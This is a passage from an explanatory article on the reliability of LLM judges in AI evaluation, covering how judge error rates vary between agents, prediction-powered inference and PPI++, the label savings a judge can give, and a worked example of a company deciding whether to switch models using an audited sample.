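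Some of this damage comes from sampling noise. The median J for each judge was between 0.19 and 0.38, and dividing by such small numbers magnifies any error. But when Li simulated judges whose errors didn't depend on the agent, the correction made the average error about 1.7 times as large, compared with 5.2 times for the real judges, so much of the damage comes from error rates that differ between agents. The damage also varies by judge. On the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 did assess, the correction raised its average error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

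Without correction, the judges led to a different conclusion from the tests in 11 of the 60 comparisons. In eight of these, the judge found a clear improvement that the tests didn't confirm. For one change to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate fell by 0.4 points according to the tests but rose by 9.6 points according to GPT-6 Sol. Changing error rates may not explain the number of disagreements, though, since the simulated judges disagreed with the tests even more often.

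The study is observational, and stronger agents also differ in their models, settings and release dates, so it can't show that greater ability makes their mistakes harder to catch. It has only one author, who kept the code and the individual verdicts private. GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges, helped to design the study, analyse the data and write the paper.

Another weakness is that the tests used as the reference sometimes reject good patches. If they rejected good patches from strong agents more often, the judges would seem to be fooled more often than they were. Li had GPT-5.5 review 175 patches that failed the tests but most judges accepted, and it disputed the test result for 41 of them. The disputes weren't more common for stronger agents, which is reassuring, but GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges. Li planned a review by two people, but they had not yet labelled any patches.

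### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

A safer approach is to label a random sample of the current answers and use the judge's verdicts only to sharpen the estimate. This is prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes as a growing area of AI evaluation. For a success rate, the formula is

estimate = L + λ × (A − S)

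L is the share of correct answers in the labelled sample, A is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, and S is the share it accepts in the labelled sample. The weight λ determines how much the verdicts count.

Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions and the judge accepts 72% of the answers. Experts label a random sample of 100 answers and find 64% correct, while the judge accepts 75% of the same 100. The judge's higher acceptance rate on the sample suggests the sample is slightly better than the full set. The estimate is 64 + λ(72 − 75), which gives 61% when λ is 1 and 62.5% when λ is 0.5. A judge that is too lenient raises both acceptance rates by about the same amount, so its leniency largely cancels out.

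A version called PPI++ uses the data to choose λ, the weight given to the judge's verdicts, so that the estimate is as precise as possible. A judge whose verdicts are useless gets a weight near zero. Fixing λ at 1 can make the estimate less precise than leaving the judge out. With 80 labelled tasks per comparison, Li found that the average interval was 19.8 points wide with λ fixed at 1 and 14.9 points wide without the judge.

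The labelled sample has to represent the answers under evaluation. Lee and colleagues show that the method becomes biased when the share of correct answers in the sample differs from the share in the answers under evaluation. Drawing the sample at random from those answers avoids this.

When labels are very scarce, it may work better to accept a little bias in exchange for a less variable estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this by estimating the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the judge's error rates within ranges that the labels support. In the paper's tests, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when combined with grouping cases by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few labels.

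### How many labels a judge can save

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. At best, the verdicts multiply the value of each label by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.5 makes 100 labels worth about 133, and it takes a correlation of 0.71 to make them worth 200.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge marks 90 of the 100 correctly. Even if the judge catches all ten wrong answers, its ten mistakes must be rejections of right answers, so half of its 20 rejections are wrong. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the true labels (ρ²) is then 0.44, and 100 true labels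 combined with the judge's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 180 true labels alone.

Dorner and colleagues measured even smaller savings in practice. Their limit matters most for the newest models, because a developer may have no stronger model to use as the judge. A judge that is clearly more accurate than the model it evaluates can save more.

Judges usually save even less labelling when the tester is comparing two versions. The versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so only the tasks where their results differ help show which is better. Li simulated paired audits, in which the tester labels both versions' results on the same random tasks. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts through PPI++ narrowed the average interval from 14.9 points to 14.2, or about 5%. For web agents, the interval narrowed by 13%.

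Small differences require many labels with or without a judge. Li describes two versions that differ by 5 points in success rate and have different outcomes on 25% of tasks. Detecting the difference within a set of 500 tasks, with 80% power, takes about 305 labelled tasks without a judge and 276 with a fairly good one. To show that the difference also holds for future tasks, a tester would need about 778 without a judge and 613 with one, both more than the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

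### Alone, with an audit, or not at all

| Use of the judge | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Alone | Mistakes are cheap and easy to reverse, as when choosing which of ten prototypes to test further |
| With an audit | The decision matters, and experts or tests can label a random sample of the current answers |
| Not at all | J is close to zero on the current answers, or a direct check costs little |

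A program should replace the judge whenever it can determine which answer is right. For example, it can run tests on a piece of code, compare a number with an answer key, or verify a formal proof. On MATH-500, a simple program that compared final answers was far more reliable than a model judge. Even when only some tasks have tests, those tests can supply labels, so experts can spend more of their time on the other tasks.

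Test results can be wrong too, and a judge can help find the mistakes. GPT-5.5 disputed the test result for 23% of the failed patches that most of Li's judges had accepted, and for 49% of the passing patches that most had rejected. When the judges all agreed with the tests, it disputed only about 3% of the results. People checking a benchmark could therefore start with the cases where judges and tests disagree.

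### A worked decision

Suppose a tutoring company uses model X to answer students' physics questions and is considering model Y, which costs more. It decides in advance to switch only if the 95% confidence interval for Y's lead in accuracy is entirely above zero. Both models answer 2,000 recent questions, and a judge marks 78% of X's answers and 84% of Y's as right. The margin of error on this 6-point lead is about 2 points, so the company would switch if it relied on the judge alone.

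The company instead has physics teachers mark both models' answers to 200 of the questions, chosen at random. The teachers don't know which model wrote each answer or what the judge decided.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct according to the teachers | 150 of 200 (75%) | 154 of 200 (77%) |
| Accepted by the judge | 154 of 200 (77%) | 168 of 200 (84%) |
| Correct answers the judge accepted | 138 of 150 (92%) | 142 of 154 (92%) |
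| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 16 of 50 (32%) | 26 of 46 (57%) |

Y leads X by 2 points according to the teachers but by 7 according to the judge. The judge recognises correct answers from both models equally well but accepts many more of Y's wrong ones. Correcting Y's score with the error rates measured on X would exaggerate Y's lead further, putting Y at (84 − 32) / 0.60, or about 87%, which is 12 points ahead of X.

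Prediction-powered inference gives a better estimate by combining the teachers' grades with the judge's. The teachers' grades put Y ahead by 2 points on the 200 audited questions. The judge's grades put Y ahead by 7 points on those questions and by 6 on all 2,000. With λ at 0.3, the estimated lead is 2 + 0.3 × (6 − 7), or 1.7 points. Exactly one model was right on 44 of the 200 questions, which gives a margin of error of 6.5 points without the judge. If the correlation between the judge's differences and the teachers' is 0.4, using the judge reduces the margin to about 6 points. The interval runs from about −4 to +8, so the company keeps X.

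A larger audit could still change the decision. Detecting a true lead of 5 points with 80% power would take about 610 audited questions with the judge's verdicts, or 680 without them. At ten minutes a question, the extra 410 questions would take the teachers nearly 70 hours. If a 5-point gain wouldn't justify Y's higher price, the company has no reason to pay for the larger audit.
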